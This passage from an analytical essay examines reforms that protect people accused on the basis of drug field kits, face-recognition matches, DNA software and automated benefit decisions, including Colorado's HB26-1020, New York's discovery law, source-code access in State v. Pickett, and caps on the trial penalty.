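Colorado has chosen a weaker version, in which the defendant must request a laboratory test. Its law HB26-1020 took effect on 26 March 2026. Police who use a colour test and suspect someone only of low-level possession must now issue a summons (an order to appear in court) instead of making an arrest. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1020* (2026) explains that before a defendant in a possession case accepts a plea deal, the court must warn them that colour tests can give false positives and are inadmissible in court. The court must also tell them that they can plead not guilty and request a test by an accredited laboratory.

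The state's House of Representatives voted 65 to 0 for a version that would have told defendants the kits have "known error rates" (Colorado General Assembly, *Colorimetric Field Drug Tests in Drug Possessions*, 2026). The final wording is more accurate, because nobody knows the rates.

In the earlier formula, the summons lowers the waiting cost because the person waits at home. The warning may lower the perceived chance of losing, and the right to a laboratory test should lower the testing cost. But defendants have to reject the plea offer to use that right, and the staff's summary mentions no duty on prosecutors to keep the offer open. Someone like Albritton, who didn't know what was on the floor of her car, might also assume that the kit was right.

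The legislature's staff expect the law to add little work for courts and public defenders, which suggests they do not foresee many extra tests or trials. The law does not require the state to record which test police used in each case. The Department of Public Safety estimated that tracking this would cost $8,800. Without such records, it will be hard to find out whether the warning changes anyone's plea.

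A right to request a test has the advantage of focusing the laboratory on doubtful cases, because innocent people have more reason to use it. Suppose 1,000 people are about to plead guilty after a positive kit result, and 37 of them had no drugs. If half of the innocent people and a tenth of the guilty ones request a test, the laboratory tests about 115 samples, and 18 or 19 innocent people still plead guilty. Testing every sample would catch nearly all 37. At an assumed $100 per test, the extra 885 tests would cost $88,500, or about $4,800 for each additional false conviction avoided. That seems a small expense compared with the harm a felony record did to Albritton.

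Automatic testing can also come after the plea. Prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, now have the laboratory check the substance even after a defendant pleads guilty. Miller and colleagues go further and propose a conditional plea, which the defendant has an absolute right to withdraw if the laboratory finds no drugs. They would make every plea in a drug case conditional and forbid defendants to waive the test. Otherwise prosecutors could bargain for a waiver by offering a better deal.

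| Design | What triggers the test | What an innocent person can lose before the result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | The defendant pleads not guilty and asks | Time, usually at home if the charge is low-level possession |
| Houston | Every field-test case, before a plea | Time, in jail if the person cannot get bail |
| Conditional plea | Every plea | Part of the sentence, and whatever the conviction costs in the meantime |

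The case for automatic checks is even stronger outside the criminal courts. A warning given in court reaches the defendant, but a benefit claimant whose letter went to an old address won't know to request a check. Checks made only on request would therefore miss the people who lose by default.

### Corroborating a face match

Police have to confirm a face match with evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as fingerprints, payments or the location of a phone. Newswav's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that Detroit police no longer arrest people on a match alone. Under the rules that followed the city's 2024 settlement, a photo lineup built on the match is not enough either, because the witness is judging the same resemblance that the software detected.

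The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief in Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. Woodruff lost in August 2025. The judge held that her lawyer had not shown the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup, so Detroit's new rules require more than the court did.

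S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, went further in November 2026, in a case without a lineup. Florence police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) describes the lawsuit's allegation that the software had also returned a second man who looked very different. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

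The ruling lets the lawsuit continue without deciding who was at fault, and the detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. If a lineup is enough, as it was in Woodruff's case, police could satisfy the ruling by showing the match to a witness, which would do little to protect an innocent person who looks like the suspect.

Written policies have not been enough to prevent such arrests. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence department already treated face matches only as leads. A policy published by the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet also states that a match "does not establish probable cause". In Nevada, a Reno officer testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that he had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.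 A rule is more likely to work if someone other than the investigating officer enforces it, such as a judge who refuses a warrant or a prosecutor who is not allowed to accept a plea.

That person also needs to see contrary evidence, because an officer who has to supply only one confirming fact can leave out everything else. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer in Robert Dillon's case left contrary evidence out of his warrant application.

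Requiring corroboration before an arrest would leave some guilty people free. A laboratory should confirm nearly every real drug sample, but many guilty people leave no trace except their face on a camera. Suppose police find independent evidence against 60% of real culprits and 2% of innocent candidates. Of the eleven people in the earlier search of a million faces, police would on average arrest 0.6 culprits and 0.2 innocent people, so about 75% of those arrested would be guilty. But 40% of the culprits found by the software would stay free unless other evidence turned up. That may be acceptable for shoplifting but is harder to accept for a series of violent robberies, although police could keep investigating a suspect they cannot yet arrest.

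### Delay and detention

A confirmation rule can hurt the people it should protect if they have to wait in jail for the result. Miller and colleagues recount that Dasha Fincher spent nearly three months in a Georgia jail because she could not afford a $1 million bond after a drug test kit reacted to what she said was cotton candy. The laboratory found no drugs. A rule against early pleas would not have released her any sooner, and it would have prevented her from leaving jail through an early plea, as Albritton did after 21 days. Bail research finds that detention pushes many people to plead guilty, so a confirmation rule that prolongs detention adds to that pressure.

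Most of the delay comes from samples waiting to be tested. Some Houston samples went untested for up to four years. In South Carolina, results could take up to six months, but a college football player who had hired a lawyer, and who said the supposed cocaine on his car was bird droppings, got his in eight days. If a laboratory could test everyone's sample within a week, an innocent person in Albritton's position would spend seven days in jail waiting for the result, compared with 21 if she pleaded guilty. If the result took six months, pleading guilty would get her home far sooner.

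More accurate portable equipment could shorten the wait. Handheld Raman spectrometers, which identify a substance from its chemical structure, can cost more than $20,000 each, but a study for the National Institute of Justice found their long-run cost comparable to that of disposable kits. They would reduce false accusations, but they still make errors, so laboratory tests would still be needed.

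A conditional plea lets someone leave jail without waiting for the laboratory, but only if the sentence is short. Cody Gregg, a homeless man in Oklahoma, pleaded guilty to cocaine trafficking hoping to get out of jail, but received 15 years. The supposed cocaine was powdered milk from a food pantry. To help someone in his position, the law would have to require release while the test is pending, or set a deadline for the prosecution to produce a result or let the person go.

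When police have a face match, they can often avoid the problem by looking for corroboration before they make an arrest. The suspect is at home and may not know about the search, so an extra week of checking does him no harm. However, a dangerous culprit would also stay free for that week.

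## Disclosing evidence before the choice and delaying loss until review

Many kinds of evidence have no second test as decisive as a laboratory's, but officials can still change when people see the evidence and when they bear the loss. An accused person usually has to choose whether to contest before seeing much of the evidence, and loses liberty or income before anyone reviews the decision. Some reforms disclose the evidence before the choice, and others postpone the loss until after the review. In the formula for the cost of contesting, p × L + W + T, disclosure mainly changes the perceived chance of losing (p) and the testing cost (T), while postponing the loss lowers the waiting cost (W).

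### What American prosecutors can withhold before a plea

The US Constitution requires prosecutors to give the defence important favourable evidence before a trial, but it requires less before a guilty plea. Immigration agents found 30 kilograms of marijuana in Angela Ruiz's luggage, and prosecutors offered to recommend taking six months off a likely sentence of 18 to 24 months. In return, she had to plead guilty and waive her right to information that could discredit the government's witnesses. She refused the waiver, so the prosecutors withdrew the offer. She later pleaded guilty and did not get the reduction.

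In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not disclose impeachment information before a plea. Justice Breyer wrote the opinion, and no justice dissented. He reasoned that this information matters more to the fairness of a trial than to whether a plea is voluntary, and that its value depends on what the defendant already knows about the case. The plea agreement offered to Ruiz also still required prosecutors to provide any information "establishing the factual innocence of the defendant".

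The other candidates from a face search, or a program's error rate on blurry images, would rarely establish that anyone is innocent. Like information about a witness's honesty, they show how far to trust the accusation, so a prosecutor could argue that under *Ruiz* their disclosure can wait until trial. Breyer's point about what defendants already know also applies better to guilty people than to innocent ones.

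Some courts have gone further and applied *Ruiz* to evidence of innocence. *Unintelligent Decision-Making* (Luna and Redlich, 2020) describes George Alvarez, who pleaded guilty to assaulting an officer in Brownsville, Texas, as a ninth-grade special-education student. Four years into his sentence, a video emerged that led a Texas court to declare him innocent. He sued the city, but in 2018 a federal appeals court held that he had no constitutional right to such evidence because he had pleaded guilty.

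State law can require more than the Constitution does. By 2019, 18 American states had open-file policies, under which prosecutors share most or all of their file, but only 11 had laws that explicitly covered disclosure before a plea.

### An experiment with full and partial files

Luna and Redlich tested whether seeing the full file changes the decision to plead guilty. They asked 100 people, mostly university students, to imagine being charged with robbing and badly injuring a man in his home. Half imagined they were guilty and half that they were innocent. They could plead guilty and probably serve 2 to 5 years, or go to trial with a stated 65% chance of conviction and a likely sentence of 10 to 17 years if convicted.

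Half of each group received the full file. The other half received interviews in which 25 of the 48 questions were blacked out, as were all four passages that pointed to another suspect, the victim's estranged wife. She stood to collect a million dollars in life insurance if he died before their divorce.

| | Full file | Partial file |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the evidence, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
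| Average estimate of the chance of conviction | 53% | 64% |
| Accepted the plea | 30% | 40% |
| Accepted the plea, "guilty" participants only | 56% | 76% |

People with the full file thought the evidence was weaker and a conviction less likely, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in guilty pleas was not significant, and with 50 people in each group, the results were consistent with anything from a fall of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 9. Only two of the 50 innocent participants pleaded guilty, so there were almost no false pleas for disclosure to prevent. In an online follow-up, 20% of innocent participants pleaded guilty, but Luna and Redlich again found no sign that disclosure affected innocent and guilty people differently.

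The size of the trial penalty may also explain the weak effect. Taking the middle of each range, participants were choosing between 3.5 years and a risk of 13.5 years, so pleading guilty was the better choice once the chance of conviction passed about 26%. Both groups estimated a far higher chance than that, so under the formula everyone should have accepted the offer, with or without the full file. Most people refused, perhaps because none of them would really go to prison.

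The full file was also more favourable to the defendant by design, so the experiment shows that people respond to favourable evidence when they see it. A full file containing fingerprints or a clear video might have had the opposite effect.

### New York's discovery law

New York used to let prosecutors withhold much of their evidence until just before trial. In Law360's *NY Discovery Reform Feud Simmers Between DAs, Defenders*, a Legal Aid lawyer imagines what an innocent client who takes a plea is thinking: "I can't afford to wait. And I don't know what they have."

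Since January 2020, New York law has required prosecutors to share their evidence without waiting for a request. Rodriguez (2025), in *Discovery Reform in New York*, lists 21 kinds of material they must disclose, including witness statements and scientific tests. Prosecutors have 20 days if the defendant is in jail and 35 if not, and can often get another 30. Anything the police hold legally counts as in the prosecutor's possession, so a prosecutor cannot blame the police for failing to pass it on.

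Plea offers have their own disclosure deadline. If prosecutors make an offer before a felony indictment, they must disclose the evidence at least three days before the offer expires. At later stages, they must disclose it at least seven days before. A defendant can give up this right, but prosecutors generally cannot do what Ruiz's prosecutors did and make giving it up a condition of the deal.

The penalty for breaking the plea rule is oddly limited. If a defendant turned down an offer because prosecutors had not disclosed some evidence, and prosecutors will not renew the offer, the court must at least bar that evidence from trial. This protects a defendant who would have pleaded guilty if they had known how strong the case was, but not an innocent person who accepts the offer without seeing how weak the case is.

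The law also does not require automatic disclosure of all automated evidence. Since 2022, automatic disclosure has not applied to most minor traffic cases, so a driver who wants the records behind a speed reading has to ask a court for them. The automatic rules probably wouldn't cover a vendor's source code either, unless the police have a copy. The defendant would then have to show a court that they cannot get equivalent information without "undue hardship".

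The most powerful sanction is dismissal under New York's speedy-trial law, which gives prosecutors six months to be ready for trial in most felony cases and 90 days for the more serious misdemeanours. Since 2020, they generally cannot count as ready until they certify that they have disclosed the evidence. *While Gone from the Headlines, New York Still Needs to Address Discovery* (Rempel, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cases courts dismissed because prosecutors ran out of time.

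| Cases dismissed under the speedy-trial law | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanours, New York City | 9% | 48% |
| Misdemeanours, the city's suburbs | 1% | 5% |
| Misdemeanours, rest of the state | 2% | 4% |
| Felonies after indictment, all regions | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The same law applied across the state, so the surge in New York City probably had much to do with how city officials carried out the law. Prosecutors there met their final disclosure deadline in fewer than 17% of felony indictments in 2024. According to Gothamist's *4 charts that explain how discovery reform has affected New York's criminal* (2025), Michael Rempel, who directed the research, suspects that heavy caseloads and slow transfers of evidence from the police contributed.

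Manhattan Institute's *Destroyed by Discovery*, a report critical of the law, finds that guilty pleas in the city fell from 45% of completed cases in 2019 to 21% in 2021, while dismissals rose from 44% to 69%. The pandemic disrupted the courts in the same years, so the law cannot account for all of the change. The fall in pleas almost matches the rise in dismissals, which suggests that dismissals replaced pleas. Trials did not replace them, since fewer than 0.5% of cases went to trial and that share had fallen too, according to *Speed Case Discovery with NYPD Databases*, an op-ed on the New York State Senate's website.

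We can learn little from these figures about whether people make better choices after seeing the evidence, because a missed deadline ends a case whether or not the defendant is guilty. Meyers (2025) argues in *Evidence of Unfairness* that the law made prosecutors choose cases based on what they could process in time rather than what justice required. To learn whether disclosure prevents false pleas, researchers would need to compare defendants' decisions before and after they received the file.

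In 2025 the legislature made dismissals harder to obtain. A judge can now reject a prosecutor's certificate only if the prosecutor failed to act in good faith and with due diligence, and the defence normally has 35 days to challenge it. In *People v. Guevarez* (2026), Goodwin, a Bronx judge, described the changes as "fine-tuning". Governor Kathy Hochul and prosecutors had said that defence lawyers delayed their objections to win dismissals, but Newsday reported that state data did not show how often this happened.

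A defendant in jail may still be unable to wait for the evidence. If prosecutors offer immediate release to someone arrested yesterday, they must keep the offer open until they have disclosed the evidence. But the defendant would have to spend the weeks before disclosure in jail, and could go home at once by giving up the right to see the evidence.

### Access to source code

General disclosure rules often leave open whether a defendant can examine the software itself. New Jersey prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and the DNA program TrueAllele linked him to mixed DNA samples from a gun and a ski mask. A California court had refused to give Martell Chubbs the program's source code. Pickett's lawyers wanted their experts to read the code before a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use at trial.

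In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the company behind a DNA program said that its roughly 170,000 lines of code would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. It offered to let an expert view the code under supervision if the expert accepted liability of $1 million for any leak. A New Jersey appeals court instead ordered access to the code and related documents under a court's confidentiality order. The court pointed to other DNA programs in which outside reviewers or users had found errors after the software was in use.

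The ruling sent the case back so that the defence could examine TrueAllele before the hearing, but it did not find the program unreliable. Two years later, the same court ordered disclosure about a face search in Arteaga's case, and in June 2026 the state's Supreme Court took up the question in *State v. Miles*. Lesley explains in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (2026) that prosecutors there must now identify the face recognition tools they used and show how they used them in the case.

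*Miles* addresses a problem that did not arise in *Pickett*, where the defendant already knew about the software. Lesley cites a 2025 Michigan case in which a court rejected as "too speculative" a request to find out whether police had run a face search. The defendant needed that information to prove there had been a search. Lesley says vendors could still claim trade secrets under *Miles*, and points to an Idaho law that bars such claims for software that assesses defendants before trial.

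New York's highest court took a different approach to TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield had been convicted of murder after prosecutors showed the jury the program's results, and he argued that he should have had the source code. The court upheld his conviction. It relied on studies comparing the program's results with known samples to conclude that scientists generally regarded the program as reliable. It also held that the code was not a witness he had a right to confront, since his lawyer had been able to question the program's creator.

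The courts disagreed partly about what counts as a good test. A study on known samples can miss a fault that appears only with unusual samples, such as a mixture from several relatives. The defence is more likely to find such a fault if it can run the program and read the code.

*Pickett* does more for bargaining power than *Wakefield* because it applies earlier. A defendant with access to the code before the reliability hearing can use an expert's findings in plea negotiations. *Wakefield* was decided about seven years after the trial, and someone who had pleaded guilty to avoid that trial would probably never have reached the appeal.

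### When disclosure strengthens the case

Disclosure can also lead people to plead guilty. Suppose a burglar thinks the only evidence is a face match and puts the chance of conviction at 10%. The file shows that police also found his fingerprints on the safe, which raises the chance to 80%. If the plea offer is 12 months and the sentence after a trial conviction would be 60, he would now do better to plead guilty.

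A change in the overall plea rate is a poor measure of whether disclosure works. If disclosure persuades ten innocent people to contest and ten guilty people to plead guilty, the rate stays the same even though 20 people have made a more accurate choice. Prosecutors also benefit, because they avoid ten trials they would have won.

### Keeping benefits and money during an appeal

Disclosure does not help much if the person runs out of money before the appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged a system that let officials stop their welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first because stopping the payments might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court also required that recipients receive the reasons in time to prepare, be able to question opposing witnesses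 and have an impartial person decide.

The court limited this protection six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It reasoned that people on disability benefits were not necessarily poor, and that doctors' reports were more reliable than the witness accounts often at issue in welfare cases. George Eldridge had meanwhile lost his home to foreclosure. An agency might make the same argument about software today, saying that an objective calculation leaves little for a hearing to correct. Robodebt shows the weakness of that argument, since its arithmetic was correct but relied on a false assumption about people's earnings.

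Continuing payments during an appeal removes part of the cost of waiting but may leave the person in debt. Suppose a woman receives £400 a month and her appeal takes five months. If the payments stop, she may fall behind on rent even if she later wins and receives the arrears. If they continue and she loses, she may have to repay £2,000. Someone who fears debt might turn down the payments or drop the appeal. An agency could avoid this by not recovering payments from people who appealed in good faith.

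A similar rule can apply when the government demands money. An American taxpayer who receives a formal notice of unpaid income tax usually has 90 days to challenge it in the US Tax Court, and the tax authority normally cannot collect the disputed amount until the court decides. Interest keeps accruing, so the taxpayer has some reason not to delay.

Both rules usually protect only people who respond in time, so they would not have helped Kristen Mendyk in Michigan, who did not know about the accusation against her. To protect people like her, an agency would have to postpone collection until it had reached the person or until someone independent had checked the debt.

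### Release before trial

For a defendant in jail, release is the equivalent of continued benefits. The bail studies described earlier suggest that release would prevent some guilty pleas, and it also makes a defence easier to prepare.

In 2023 a task force of the American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, called for an end to using bail or detention to induce guilty pleas. Dervan and colleagues, who served on the task force, explain its proposal that prosecutors should not ask for bail when a conviction would be unlikely to lead to jail.

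The main objection is that released people may commit crimes or fail to return to court. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention in Philadelphia and Miami prevented some crime before trial but had no net effect on crime, because people who had been detained committed more offences later. Like the other estimates based on differences between judges, this one does not cover people whom every judge would detain.

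### Limiting the trial penalty

A defendant who is out of custody and has the full file may still plead guilty if losing at trial would mean a much longer sentence. The task force said that a substantial difference between the plea offer and the sentence after trial penalises people for using their right to a trial. The Plea Bargaining Blog's *ABA Adopts the 14 Principles on Plea Bargaining* (2023) reports that the whole association adopted the task force's principles in August 2023. According to NPR's *The vast majority of criminal cases end in plea bargains* (2023), the principles also call for access to the evidence before a plea, and for prosecutors to stop demanding that defendants waive the right to favourable information.

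Dervan and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the gap between plea and trial sentences. A legislature could cap it, repeal mandatory minimum sentences, or let judges go below them. Judges could also give the same reduction for accepting responsibility after a trial as before one, so that people could dispute the evidence without losing the reduction.

A cap can help innocent people while preserving most guilty pleas from people who face strong evidence. Suppose the offer is 12 months, and waiting and testing together are as bad as 3 months in prison.

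| Sentence after trial | Cost of contesting at a 25% chance of conviction | Cost of contesting at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 18 | 57 |
| 18 months | 7.5 | 19.2 |

With a trial sentence of 60 months, both people should plead guilty. With a cap of 18 months, only the person facing weak evidence should go to trial. The cap separates people by how likely they think they are to be convicted. An innocent person with a convincing false match against them may therefore still plead guilty, and a guilty person facing weak evidence may go to trial.

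The NDAA (2023), America's largest association of prosecutors, denies that there is a trial penalty. It argues that a defendant who turns down an offer and loses has simply taken a risk that turned out badly. It also says the largest gaps between plea offers and sentences after trial often occur in weak cases, for example when a key witness has disappeared and the prosecutor offers a generous deal to avoid losing.

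This reasonably explains why offers can be so low, but generous offers in weak cases also tempt innocent people who would probably have won. The NDAA's stronger point is that some people benefit from lenient offers. Defendants who were going to lose would be worse off if a cap forced prosecutors to withdraw a 12-month offer without reducing the 60-month sentence.

Queens Daily Eagle's *Hochul signs law giving judges more flexibility in criminal sentencing* (2026) reports that New York judges can now sentence people below a legal minimum if prosecutors agree. Post-Journal's *Hochul signs plea bargain bill* (2026) describes this as a way to negotiate lower sentences in plea deals. The law may spare some people years in prison. But a prosecutor has less reason to agree after winning a trial, so the law could also widen the gap between the sentences people get for pleading guilty and for losing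 at trial. The task force's version would let the judge decide, which would make the lower sentence available after a trial too.

### Help that does not depend on one person

All these protections work better for someone who has a lawyer and the energy to contest a decision. Other designs shift that work to an institution or a group.

A state can pay for a defendant's expert. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court required this for poor defendants whose sanity was in serious dispute, but courts have disagreed about other kinds of experts. In the earlier prison example, an expert who discredited a face match reduced the loss from contesting to the equivalent of 9 months in prison, so the person could refuse an offer of 12 months but not one of 8. If the state paid for the expert, the loss would fall to about 6 months, and the person could refuse both offers.

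A group can share the cost of testing a system, as the sub-postmasters did in their lawsuit over Horizon, but legal costs can use up most of what it wins. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but only about £12 million was left for the claimants after legal costs and payments to the case's funders. A group case can also take years, as Idaho's dispute over care budgets did, so claimants need an early order that stops the harm while the case continues.

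Automatic review requires even less from the person. Medicare Advantage plans must send the appeals they reject to an independent reviewer, and an agency could do the same with a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. For guilty pleas, Dervan and colleagues cite a proposal for a "trial lottery", which would send randomly chosen cases to a jury despite the plea. In the federal system, a lottery of 1% of the guilty pleas from 2025 would have added about 650 trials, in a year with 1,563 convictions at trial. Checking the evidence in those cases would be cheaper than trying them and could still reveal a faulty program.

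When someone finds a fault, past cases may also need correcting. A Massachusetts case, *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), concerned a breath-testing machine used on suspected drunk drivers. The state office responsible for the machines had withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations. The state's highest court excluded years of test results and allowed challenges to about 27,000 convictions, including ones based on guilty pleas.

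People who had pleaded guilty still had to ask a court to reopen their cases and show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about the misconduct. This is hard to prove years later, especially for someone who pleaded guilty mainly to get out of jail. The task force recommended giving people who plead guilty the same access to later review of innocence claims as people convicted at trial. Because many people will never hear about the ruling, an institution could also contact everyone affected and reopen the cases itself.

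The table shows how each design changes the burden of contesting. It omits reopening past cases, which instead reduces the harm to people who have already conceded.

| Design | Perceived chance of losing (p) | Loss (L) | Waiting cost (W) | Testing cost (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before the choice | Falls or rises with the evidence | Same | Rises if disclosure is slow | Falls |
| Access to source code | Falls if an expert finds a fault | Same | Rises during the review | Falls, but experts are still expensive |
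| Benefits continue during appeal | Same | Rises if the person must repay | Falls | Same |
| Debt collection waits | Same | Rises with any interest | Falls | Same |
| Release before trial | May fall | Same | Falls | May fall |
| Cap on the trial penalty | Same | Falls | Same | Same |
| State-funded expert | Falls if the expert finds a fault | Same | Rises if experts are scarce | Falls |
| Group challenge | Falls if the group finds evidence | Same | Rises unless a court stops the harm | Falls for each person |
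| Automatic review | Falls if the review finds a fault | Same | Falls if the loss waits for the review | Falls |

### Costs and side effects

Several of these designs make contests slower or more expensive. In *Ruiz*, Breyer worried that early disclosure would make prosecutors prepare for trial before negotiating, and so lose much of what a plea saves. New York's experience partly supports this, since prosecutors complained to researchers about "chasing paper" instead of preparing cases. Much of that work is collecting files from the police, which better computer systems could reduce. Disclosing a face search should take even less work if the software automatically saves the original image, the edits and the list of candidates.

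The NDAA warns that trying any sizeable share of cases would overwhelm the courts. This is a serious problem if reforms lead many guilty people to demand trials, but less so if prosecutors respond by dropping weak cases early, because a dropped case needs neither a plea nor a trial.

Postponing the loss can also attract appeals from people who only want to delay it. Suppose 100 people appeal after losing a benefit of £400 a month, half of them are ineligible, and decisions take three months. Continued payments to the ineligible half would cost £60,000, some of which the agency could recover. Halving the wait would halve that cost without leaving eligible people short of money. The US Tax Court can charge people up to $25,000 for bringing a case mainly to cause delay, but such a penalty can deter honest people who are unsure whether they have a good case.

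Secrecy is sometimes justified. Breyer cited the danger to witnesses and undercover investigations, and New York lets prosecutors withhold some witnesses' identities. These reasons rarely apply to a program's error rate or the age of a photograph. Where a vendor has a real trade secret, a judge can restrict who sees it, as in *Pickett*.

Prosecutors and agencies may also respond to one reform by increasing pressure elsewhere. In his dissent in *Goldberg*, Justice Hugo Black predicted that officials who could not stop payments quickly would investigate applicants for longer before paying them anything. New applicants would then have to wait longer, with no existing payments to continue in the meantime.

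A prosecutor facing a cap on the trial penalty could file more serious charges, raising both the plea offer and the sentence after trial. Suppose the law limits a trial sentence to one and a half times the offer, and the prosecutor raises the offer to 40 months and the trial sentence to 60. If a person has a 25% chance of conviction and the burden of waiting and testing is equivalent to 3 months, their expected loss from contesting is 18 months, so they should still refuse the offer. Anyone who loses at trial then gets a much longer sentence, even though the heavier charges don't make this person plead guilty.

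The prosecutor could also offer probation instead of prison, or oppose pretrial release so that a plea becomes the defendant's quickest way out of jail. A cap that counts only months in prison would not limit either tactic.
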